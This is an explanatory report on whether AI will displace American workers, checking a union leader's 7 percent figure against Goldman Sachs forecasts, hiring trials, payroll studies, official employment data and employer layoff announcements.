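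Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. That is about one more offer per hundred applicants, or a 12 percent increase. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

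Much of the improvement in retention comes from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6 percent more likely to be employed after a month. The offer rate may have been higher partly because the AI covered more of the required topics, as the transcripts suggest. But recruiters reviewed their own interviews in the human group and the AI's in the other, and they may be more generous when judging interviews they didn't conduct. The trial can't separate these two explanations.

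Given a choice, 78 percent of applicants picked the AI interviewer. Only 3.3 percent of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of those interviewed by a human. These are applicants' impressions, but they suggest that the people Shuler would rely on instead of biased software may be biased too. But 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7 percent of interviews.

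The trial supports part of Shuler's position, since people made every hiring decision. It fits less well with her hope that AI will augment workers, because the agent replaced recruiters in one of their most time-consuming tasks. Some of the time saved went back into review, since recruiters needed about twice as long to assess an AI-led interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

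In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* adds that involuntary terminations did not differ significantly between the groups, though this is not evidence about whether software should dismiss workers. A month is also a short time in a job, and results from call centers in the Philippines may not hold in workplaces where interviewers have to judge more specialized skills. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the trial ended. The firm had no role in the analysis.

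### AI as an aid

Jabarian and Henkel also summarize several trials in which AI assisted workers. AI tools helped customer support staff resolve problems more quickly and programmers write code faster. But AI business advice had uneven effects on entrepreneurs' revenues and profits, and a tool for consultants raised or lowered their productivity depending on the task.

Shuler's hope would be more persuasive if AI helped the people in the weakest position in the job market. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) tested this outside the workplace with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. Participants solved a business problem online, and some were randomly given an AI assistant. The assistant improved everyone's performance, but people with less education gained substantially more.

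All of them then did another exercise without AI, and differences in education still affected how well they did. The assistant had narrowed the gap in what people could produce while using it, but it had not made them equally skilled. A worker who relied on such a tool could be at a disadvantage again after moving to an employer that didn't provide it.

Beginners don't always benefit. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people comparable to early-career office workers study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised average performance, but how much each person gained depended on skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted it. People who lacked that skill gained little, and some did worse. The results of the two experiments can both be right, because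 participants had to solve a problem in one and learn a subject in the other.

Higher output in a short trial doesn't show whether a tool augments workers in Shuler's sense, because the trial ends before the employer decides what to do with the time saved. But employers have some influence over who benefits at the start. When Anand and Idan gave participants diagrams of the main concepts, the participants' results became more even, which suggests that handing out an AI tool without guidance will mostly help staff who already know how to use it.

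## Forecasts: could 7 percent of workers lose their jobs?

Forecasting displacement requires predicting what employers across the economy will do with the time AI saves. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), published on March 18, is the closest match for the March forecast Shuler cited. It summarizes the work of Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team. In his main scenario, AI displaces 6 to 7 percent of workers over the about ten years businesses take to adopt it widely.

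Broadband Breakfast therefore reported the right time span, and the "next few years" in People's World's quotation is too short. Shuler used the top of the bank's range. Neither account shows her mentioning the bank's forecast that unemployment would rise by only 0.6 percentage points if the change took a decade. But Briggs warned that the effects would be "much larger" if the change happened sooner.

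Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had published the estimate seven months earlier, in August 2025. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gives a range of 3 to 14 percent under different assumptions.

### From tasks to jobs

The bank's method goes back to *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), in which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated each job's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks of more than 900 occupations and rates their difficulty from 1 to 7.

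They judged that AI could do 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity, including processing information and scheduling. They assumed it could handle tasks up to difficulty 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. Then they weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and complexity, and ruled out automation in jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. Across the US economy, 25 percent of work tasks were exposed to automation. The share was 46 percent in office and administrative jobs and 6 percent in construction.

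To convert exposed tasks into job losses, they assumed "for illustration" that AI would probably replace any job with at least half its tasks exposed and assist in jobs with 10 to 49 percent exposed. On that basis, AI would replace 7 percent of US employment, assist in 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. The 50 percent cutoff is a convenient assumption rather than a finding about employers, and it means the method counts a clerk's job as lost at 50 percent exposure but not at 49 percent.

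By January 2026 Briggs and Dong were using a different calculation, quoted in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026). They assumed that AI would eventually raise labor productivity, the output from an hour of work, by 15 percent. They then applied the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses, which again implied that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of workers.

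The two calculations probably share an input, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The 2023 model estimated from exposed tasks that productivity would rise by about 1.5 points a year for ten years, which adds up to the same 15 percent. Most of the forecast also depended on uses of AI that were not yet common. Briggs and Dong estimated in August 2025 that if existing uses spread across the economy and reduced jobs in proportion, only 2.5 percent of employment would be at risk.

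### Why 7 percent became 9

Briggs raised the estimate to about 9 percent, or 15 million workers, in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, the bank had previously inferred job losses from the number of unemployed people, but now looked at the flow of workers out of their jobs. The new method counts people who lose a job but may barely affect the unemployment figures because they find another within weeks, as well as people who drop out of those figures because they give up looking.

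It assumes that each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology destroys an additional 0.5 to 0.6 percent of jobs over the following two years. The upper figure gives the new estimate:

15 × 0.6 = 9 percent

In October Briggs added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Because the productivity assumption stayed at 15 percent, the increase from 7 to 9 percent came from a more complete count of people who lose jobs. Shuler's figure is now lower than the estimate from Goldman, the bank she cited.

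### How many people that is

The 2020 census counted 13.0 million people in Pennsylvania, so Shuler's comparison overstates the 11.4 million displaced workers by about 1.6 million. But the census count includes children and retirees. Only a little over 6 million people in Pennsylvania have jobs, which is little more than half of the forecast displacement.

The table applies Goldman's percentages to Shuler's figure of 163 million workers and spreads the totals evenly over ten years. The last column compares the results with ordinary layoffs and firings, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at roughly 20 million a year.

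| Share displaced | Workers | Per year | Compared with ordinary layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (AI uses of 2025 spread everywhere) | 4.1 million | 0.4 million | 2% |
| 3% (low end of range) | 4.9 million | 0.5 million | 2% |
| 7% (Shuler's figure) | 11.4 million | 1.1 million | 6% |
| 9% (June and October estimate) | 14.7 million | 1.5 million | 7% |
| 14% (high end of range) | 22.8 million | 2.3 million | 11% |

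Expressing the forecast as a 6 percent increase in layoffs makes it look milder than it is, because the 20 million include seasonal workers, people fired for cause and people who soon find the same kind of work elsewhere. A bookkeeper whose occupation is shrinking has more trouble finding similar work. The Bureau also counts people who lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved, abolished the position or ran short of work. There were 2.6 million of them from 2021 through 2023, or about 0.9 million a year. That number could roughly double if most of the workers AI displaced had been in their jobs that long.

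### Displaced or unemployed

Goldman's January report put the peak increase in unemployment at about 1 million people, less than a tenth of the number displaced. Both figures can be right, because the people displaced in the first year may have found work long before others lose their jobs in the eighth. Roughly:

extra unemployed at any time = displaced per year × average years out of work

If 1.14 million workers are displaced each year, they would have to spend an average of ten or eleven months without work to raise unemployment by 1 million. If everyone found a job within six months, the increase would be less than 0.6 million. The bank reached its figure differently, but this arithmetic shows how much the increase depends on how quickly people find new jobs.

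It also depends on an even pace, which Briggs's own research makes doubtful. He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and held steady while the economy grew. Companies seem to put off restructuring until they need to cut costs. If half of the 11.4 million lost their jobs in two recession years, the same formula would give about 2.5 million extra unemployed, or 1.5 percent of the labor force, in addition to those the recession put out of work.

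The January report also considered worse cases. According to the newsletter article *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse* (2026), unemployment would rise by 1.2 percentage points if AI adoption was faster or if AI displaced more workers than past technologies had. In a combined downside case, it would rise by 2.4 points, or about 4 million people.

The unemployment rate can fall without displaced workers having recovered, because someone who takes a worse-paid job counts as employed. The bank expects "significant real income losses" for some. Its study of 40 years of displacement found that younger workers had adjusted more easily by changing occupations and learning new skills, according to Fortune (2026). Workers who took vocational or technical training within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become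 unemployed again.

### Where the new jobs would come from

Goldman's forecast of a temporary rise in unemployment assumes that the economy will create enough new work. In the bank's June podcast, Briggs said that about 30 million US jobs appear each year and 29 million disappear. He said job creation would need to speed up by only 5 percent to absorb the displaced workers. His arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of 30 million is 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade.

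Briggs expects some of the jobs to involve AI skills directly and others to be new specialties in fields such as health care. Higher incomes would also create demand for more services. About a million Americans now work in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching jobs that emerged over the past 30 years. In the March article, another Goldman analyst, Evan Tylenda, predicts that meeting US power demand will require about 500,000 net new jobs by 2030. But Tylenda points out that displaced office workers may be badly suited to the jobs where people are most needed, such as electricians and home health aides.

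The historical case is less reassuring than Briggs suggests. About 60 percent of Americans work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which is good evidence that technology creates work over several generations. But the bank's 2023 report also cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showing that, since the 1980s, technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them. Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT, said on the same podcast that "no general law of economics" requires job creation to match displacement. He pointed to men without college degrees, whose employment and wages have suffered since the 1980s.

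### The biggest threat of a lifetime?

Three large job losses that many current workers remember can help test Shuler's ranking. The recession and pandemic figures below come from official US employment statistics. The estimate for Chinese imports, published in 2016, comes from Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues.

| Event | Jobs lost | Time taken | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese import competition | 2.0 to 2.4 million | 1999 to 2011 | Many of the worst-hit areas still had lower employment in 2019 |
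| 2008 recession | 8.7 million (6%) | About two years | Total employment recovered in 2014 |
| 2020 pandemic | 22 million (14%) | Two months | Total employment recovered in 2022 |
| Goldman's March forecast, as Shuler used it | 11.4 million (7%) | About ten years | The bank expects most workers to find other jobs |

Goldman's forecast is a gross count of everyone displaced, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for the 2008 recession and the pandemic. Those are net declines in employment, after subtracting jobs that other employers created. The forecast is larger than the recession's net decline of 8.7 million and smaller than the pandemic's, but many more than 8.7 million people lost a job during the recession.

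Peak unemployment is a fairer comparison, and by that measure AI would be a smaller shock than the 2008 recession or the pandemic. The unemployment rate rose by about 5 points in the recession and 11 points in the pandemic, compared with 0.6 points in Goldman's main scenario and 2.4 points in its combined downside case.

The order changes again when the losses are ranked by how long they lasted. Most people who lost work in April 2020 were waiting for a business to reopen, and many went back to the same employer. Factory towns that lost their main employer to Chinese imports had no reopening to expect. The national total was small, but people in those towns were still worse off many years later. AI could do similar lasting damage if it permanently removes the work that a group of people know how to do. The forecast is also about five times as large as the import losses, though the import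 figure is an estimate of the effect on employment rather than a gross count.

Shuler's ranking is therefore easiest to defend if she means permanent changes in the job market rather than sudden collapses. But Briggs sees a precedent for his forecast. He compared displacement of 9 percent of workers to the upheaval of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which most of Shuler's members lived through.

In its October note, Goldman examined 25 of the occupations that technology has hit hardest in the past, including typists, travel agents and bank tellers. Their employment fell by an average of 25 percent in five years, and photo processors' by nearly 60 percent, according to a Chinese report on the note, Zhao's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*. In 17 of the 25, people leaving or losing their jobs explained more of the decline than slower hiring did. That counts against the hope that employers will shrink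 these occupations mainly by not replacing people who retire.

### Higher and lower forecasts

The best-known higher forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) omits "entry-level" from his warning, which makes it much broader.

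In a labor force of about 170 million, 20 percent unemployment would mean 34 million people out of work, about 27 million more than at the January 2026 rate of 4.3 percent. Goldman's main scenario would add 1 million. Amodei's time span explains part of the difference. If employers replaced workers within a few years, the economy would have much less time to create other jobs. Reaching 20 percent would also require far more displacement than Goldman expects, because unemployment would stay below that level even if 11.4 million people lost their jobs at once.

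Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has become less pessimistic about the near term. In 2023 he said that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In May 2026 he said that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had predicted. That makes his earlier timing look wrong, but it doesn't rule out larger losses later. Both men know the technology well, but their companies sell it, and neither gave a calculation that others could check, as the bank did.

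Acemoglu expects net job losses, after counting new jobs, of "less than two to four percent" within five years. He thinks most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use AI applications, and that the most vulnerable workers are the 8 or 9 million in customer service and back-office jobs. His forecast allows for a worse outcome than Goldman's, though it sounds milder. Two to 4 percent of 163 million workers is 3.3 to 6.5 million, and a loss near the upper limit would be several times the rise in unemployment that Goldman expects. He also thinks losses could be larger in 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers rather than complementing them.

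A lower productivity forecast implies fewer displaced workers. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects generative AI to make the US economy only about 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade, because many businesses still have to redesign how they work before they benefit. At Goldman's ratio of 0.6, that would displace about 2 percent of workers, or 3.4 million people. Oxford Economics says its forecast is on the cautious side of published estimates, which run from a long-run gain of about 1 percent to more than 12 percent. Goldman's 15 percent is at the high end.

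Neil Thompson, also of MIT, doubts that exposure can predict displacement, because most jobs will be only partly automated. The effect on workers then depends on which part is automated. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the routes, so more people could do the job, and pay fell. A forecast of displacement would not count that loss of income. Spell checkers took over the simplest part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders doing more difficult work for better pay.

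### What better AI changes

AI has improved a lot since March 2026, and public models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the 2023 limit of difficulty 4 looks out of date. The bank also tested a scenario with much more powerful AI, capable of tasks at difficulty 6, such as analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital. Exposure rose only from 25 to 27 percent, because the scenario still excluded physical work, but the productivity gain nearly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.9 points a year.

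Over ten years, 2.9 points a year would add up to about 29 percent. At the ratio of 0.6, AI would displace about 17 percent of workers, or 28 million people, which is above the top of Goldman's published range. This is a rough extrapolation, because nobody knows whether a ratio drawn from past technologies would hold for a gain that large. But it suggests a forecast based on a 15 percent gain could be much too low if businesses made full use of today's systems.

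In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. For example, a company can more easily test whether a program runs than whether an AI system has handled a difficult client well.

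Thompson looks at the same delay from an employer's point of view. A system that can answer patients' questions still needs access to their private records, and running a reliable enough system may cost more than the staff it would replace. He expects large businesses to automate first and some tasks never to be worth automating. These obstacles support Briggs's ten-year span, though better AI could remove some of them by making systems cheaper and easier to install.

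Better AI is a more serious challenge to Goldman's assumption about rehiring. The bank doubts that higher unemployment would be permanent as long as people keep an advantage over machines in some kinds of work. People kept that advantage over every past technology behind the bank's historical ratios. If AI became cheaper and better than people at judgment and social interaction, and robots became cheaper and better at physical work, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into and the ratios would be a poor guide. Acemoglu calls the combination of AI and robotics the biggest wildcard, because physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy.

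AI adoption is still at an early stage. By October 2026, 23 percent of US establishments had built AI into some of their regular work, according to Zhao. In the bank's 2023 model, the ten years of large productivity gains begin only when about half of businesses have adopted AI.

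## Employment data: what has happened to jobs so far

National figures for late 2026 show no mass displacement. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers were laying off few people but also hiring few. Researchers have found the best evidence of an effect of AI in the slow hiring of young people trying to start careers in occupations exposed to it.

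### Low unemployment, slow hiring

Unemployment fell over the year without any increase in the number of people working.

| Millions of people | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 163.8 | 163.6 | −0.1 |
| Unemployed | 7.8 | 6.9 | −0.9 |
| Neither working nor looking | 103.1 | 105.3 | +2.2 |

The unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for a job. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. If that share had stayed the same and no more people had found jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1 percent. AI probably explains little of the drop, because most of it had happened by January and the population is aging. In November, only 328,000 people had given up looking because they thought there was no work for them.

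A separate survey of employers found that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Health care accounted for about 30,000 of those monthly jobs. Growth that slow would once have raised unemployment, but the economy needs fewer new jobs when fewer people join the labor force. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who says that with almost no net immigration, recent growth was "fast enough to keep the unemployment rate from rising".

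Employers hired 5.4 million people in October, while 5.2 million left or lost their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Hires equaled 3.4 percent of all jobs, and layoffs and firings 1 percent, rates that *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes as near historic lows. People with jobs are therefore fairly safe, but people without one have a harder time finding work. Workers seem to have noticed, since the share who quit fell to 2.1 percent.

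Employers have reasons to hire slowly that have nothing to do with AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation. Both make it more expensive for a company to expand.

### How totals hide losses

A large job loss in one group can have little effect on national figures. If two million people aged 22 to 25 worked in the occupations most exposed to AI and their employment fell by 13 percent, the group would lose 260,000 jobs, or 0.16 percent of total employment. Even if all of them became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.15 points, and it often moves by 0.1 points in a month. In practice, some would take other work or go back to school, so the rate would rise by less.

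Job growth in one industry can also hide losses in another. Employment in financial activities, which include banking, insurance and real estate, has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025. Health care alone added more than twice that many jobs over a year. Since few displaced office workers can move into those jobs, the national total overstates how well these workers are doing.

The loss in finance isn't clearly due to AI either, because high interest rates reduce demand for mortgages and for people to process them. In October, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which Irwin notes are among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. One month of data on openings is noisy, and not every opening leads to a hire, but employers that had stopped needing such staff would have little reason to advertise.

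Unemployment among college graduates also fell over the year, from 2.9 to 2.4 percent. Since graduates do much of the office work that AI can assist with or take over, this is some evidence against widespread displacement. But the figure covers only people aged 25 and over, so it leaves out most new graduates, who are at the center of the dispute.

### Payroll records of young workers

The most influential study of that group is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

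By July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 6 percent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had grown. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was down nearly 20 percent from its peak. These figures are not adjusted for other causes, and a struggling company might have cut young staff regardless of AI.

To account for company-wide cuts, the researchers compared workers inside the same company in the same month. If a company short of money shrinks every department by a tenth, the cuts cancel out in this comparison. A difference remains only if the company's exposed young workers fare worse than its less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to that of less exposed young workers. An update that November put the relative decline at 16 percent.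 This figure can be larger than the actual loss of jobs, because employment in the comparison group may have grown.

The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. Young people's employment held up in occupations where people mostly used AI to help with their own work. That fits Shuler's distinction between replacing and augmenting workers. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out technology companies.

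Interest rates and earlier overhiring are still serious rival explanations. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and took them from near zero to above 5 percent by mid-2023. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. A 2022 tax change also required companies to deduct software development costs over several years, which raised the short-term cost of employing programmers.

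Comparing workers within the same company controls for shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not for one that mainly affects junior programmers. A company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 could later stop hiring them but keep hiring junior accountants, which would look like an effect of AI. Excluding technology companies weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because banks and retailers hired programmers too.

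The timing of the earliest losses also weakens the AI explanation. In late 2023 fewer than one in twenty businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Employees may have been using it without their employer's knowledge, but that probably wouldn't have led the employer to stop hiring. Losses in 2024 and 2025, when the tools were better and more common, are easier to attribute to AI than losses in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

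### Companies that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger of Harvard University, compares companies instead of occupations. The two economists used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies from 2015 to 2025. They classed a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations.

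Until early 2023, junior and senior employment moved similarly at companies that adopted AI and at other companies. Junior employment at adopters then fell behind, by about 8 percent after six quarters, while senior employment continued to grow. The gap came mostly from slower hiring, and adopters did not push out more of their existing junior staff.

The steady trend before 2023 suggests the two groups were comparable. But only a small minority of companies advertised for AI specialists, and those companies are unusual. They may have planned a general shift toward fewer, more experienced staff, with AI as one part of it. They may also have hired more juniors than they needed in 2021 and 2022. The study identifies when a company became interested in AI, rather than when a tool took over a task.

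### Studies that find little change

The Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reached a calmer conclusion in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues used the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate to measure how much the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their index is:

change in mix = ½ × the sum of changes in each occupation's share, ignoring plus and minus signs

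If clerks fall from 5 to 4 percent of all workers and nurses rise from 3 to 4 percent, the index is 1 percentage point, meaning that 1 percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, by about 1 percentage point, and the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had stayed steady. The researchers found no "discernible disruption" in the overall labor market.

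This is good evidence that AI was not already displacing workers across the economy in 2025, but it is weak evidence against the Stanford result. The hypothetical loss of 260,000 young workers' jobs would move the index by less than 0.2 points, and the index wouldn't move at all if companies hired older people in the same occupations instead.

Denmark has better records, which Humlum and Vestergaard used in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared AI chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after the tools arrived.

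AI use was common, but its effect on earnings and recorded hours through 2024 was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time, which leaves employers little room to cut jobs. Ten people working 40-hour weeks would save a combined 12 hours a week, less than a third of one person's job.

The Danish study is limited because it ended before AI systems could carry out long tasks without supervision, and its average across all ages could hide a loss among beginners. Danish employers also work under different rules and union agreements than American employers do.

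In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of the AI company Anthropic measured jobs' exposure to AI partly by what people use the company's Claude models for at work. In US household survey data, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, compared with workers in jobs with no such use. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation.

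That second result was barely statistically significant. These young people may have stayed in an old job, found a different one or gone back to school. Also, 2022 was an unusually good year to look for work. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but it isn't obvious which answer would suit it, because its chief executive has predicted large job losses.

### Where the studies agree

None of these studies finds a large rise in unemployment due to AI. Those that find harm find it among people at the start of their careers, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. That fits the national pattern of few layoffs and slow hiring, although hiring is also slow for many people whose work AI can't do.

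It also differs from the pattern Goldman Sachs found for earlier technologies, where slower hiring usually mattered less. AI may be affecting jobs differently, or it may still be at an early stage, when employers leave vacancies unfilled and put off layoffs until a recession.

The main disagreement is about what caused young workers' losses. The findings seem to conflict partly because they average over different groups. A zero effect across all Danish workers in 11 occupations and a 13 percent relative decline among the youngest Americans in the most exposed jobs could both be right. In June 2026 Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, cited ADP's national employment report as showing "zero evidence of job losses because of AI", according to *AI Isn't a 'Jobpocalypse,' but Still Leads Layoffs* (2026). His reading fits the totals, but "zero evidence" is too strong because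 the Stanford researchers found their decline in ADP's individual records.

All four 2025 studies also predate much of the improvement in AI during 2026, so they can't show whether employers have since moved from hiring fewer beginners to replacing experienced staff.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes more current data. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employers give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

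Employers attributed 21,490 job cuts to AI in April 2026, the month of Shuler's speech (CME Group, 2026). The number rose to a record 38,579 in May, when AI was the leading reason for job cuts for the third month in a row (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report May 2026*, 2026). The number then dropped sharply and rose again in November.

| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
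|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 32% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| Total | 142,393 | 21% |

The November figure and the total come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the latest count. The figures for the longer periods come from subtracting one running total from another. The total is 160 percent higher than the 54,694 cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) gives for the first 11 months of 2025. Since 2023, employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI.

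Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons through November 2026, down 41 percent from the same period of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Much of that drop reflects the mass reductions in the federal workforce in 2025. Excluding government, cuts fell by about a quarter. Technology companies were an exception, announcing 178,450 cuts, up 16 percent.

The series doesn't appear to track what AI can do. AI systems improved throughout the year, yet the count in October was less than a sixteenth of November's. A few large announcements can determine whether a month's count is high or low. In November Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods maker, said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. That plan presumably explains much of the month's record for consumer products companies, though most of the jobs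 due to be cut will still exist for some time.

The job cuts announced in November came from a wider range of employers. "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies," Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record.

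The job cuts attributed to AI are small compared with ordinary turnover. At a monthly layoff rate of 1 percent, about 1.6 million people lose a job each month, or nearly 18 million in 11 months. The cuts attributed to AI equal about 0.8 percent of that total. Their yearly rate is also roughly a seventh of that implied by Shuler's 7 percent figure, if the forecast displacement were spread evenly over ten years.

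### Why companies may overstate or understate AI's role

The firm compiles its count from company announcements and the mass-layoff notices that employers send to state labor departments. CME Group advises traders to read the data with caution. More importantly, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the figures reflect what employers say and don't independently measure what caused each cut.

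The May report also gives each cut only one reason, since the cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the total. If a company's sales have fallen and it has also found that AI can answer half of its customers' questions, the entire cut is listed under either "market conditions" or "artificial intelligence", depending on which category fits the company's announcement.

A company may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI because investors tend to like that explanation better than overhiring or weak sales, which would mean admitting a mistake. Blaming AI also presents the layoffs as modernization and, if the company sells AI, advertises its product. OpenAI's Sam Altman has accused companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman has a motive too, since his company would rather not be responsible for mass layoffs.

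In other cases AI causes a layoff without taking over anyone's work. Andy Challenger said of the April figures that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing the money for them. A company that spends billions on data centers may cut its sales staff to pay for them. Those workers would lose their jobs because of AI, but this isn't displacement, because no software does what they did. Better AI wouldn't necessarily lead to more such cuts, and a fall in AI investment could end them.

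Employers have equally good reasons not to cite AI when they cut jobs. Citing it can frighten the remaining staff, attract politicians' attention and give a union grounds to demand negotiations. An employer can give a vaguer reason instead. By the end of May, companies had attributed 52,249 cuts to "restructuring" and 32,659 to "cost-cutting", and either figure could include jobs that AI had taken over. They had attributed only 1,353 to a separate category for other automation.

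The count also misses most job losses, whatever their cause. The 692,510 announced cuts equal about 4 percent of the layoffs and firings in official data, because small employers seldom issue press releases and much ordinary turnover is never announced. The count also excludes cancelled vacancies, contractors a company stops using and graduates it decides not to hire. If AI has so far affected jobs mainly by slowing hiring, as the payroll studies suggest, a count of layoffs would largely miss the effect.

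These errors run in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The count is reasonable evidence that more employers are planning around AI than in 2025. But 142,393 could be far more than the number of workers AI has displaced at the companies that made announcements, and far fewer than the number displaced nationwide. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that claims that AI is replacing workers en masse don't match the data: "Simply put, we are not seeing that". The official layoff rate supports her view, though it can't rule out smaller losses.

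### Wide use without mass displacement

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing companies, the share is above 60 percent. The survey counts a three-person design studio the same as a national retailer, and a company that uses AI to draft occasional emails the same as one that uses it to run its call center. The figure therefore gives no useful minimum for how much work AI does.

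Software development is a better place to look for displacement, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered staff to double their output with AI. The company took the gain from AI as more output. Each developer proposed twice as many code changes, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

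The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. Speeding up one step moves the delay to the next, which makes the people who do that next step harder to do without.

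Whether the remaining gain costs jobs depends on demand:

workers needed = work demanded ÷ output per worker

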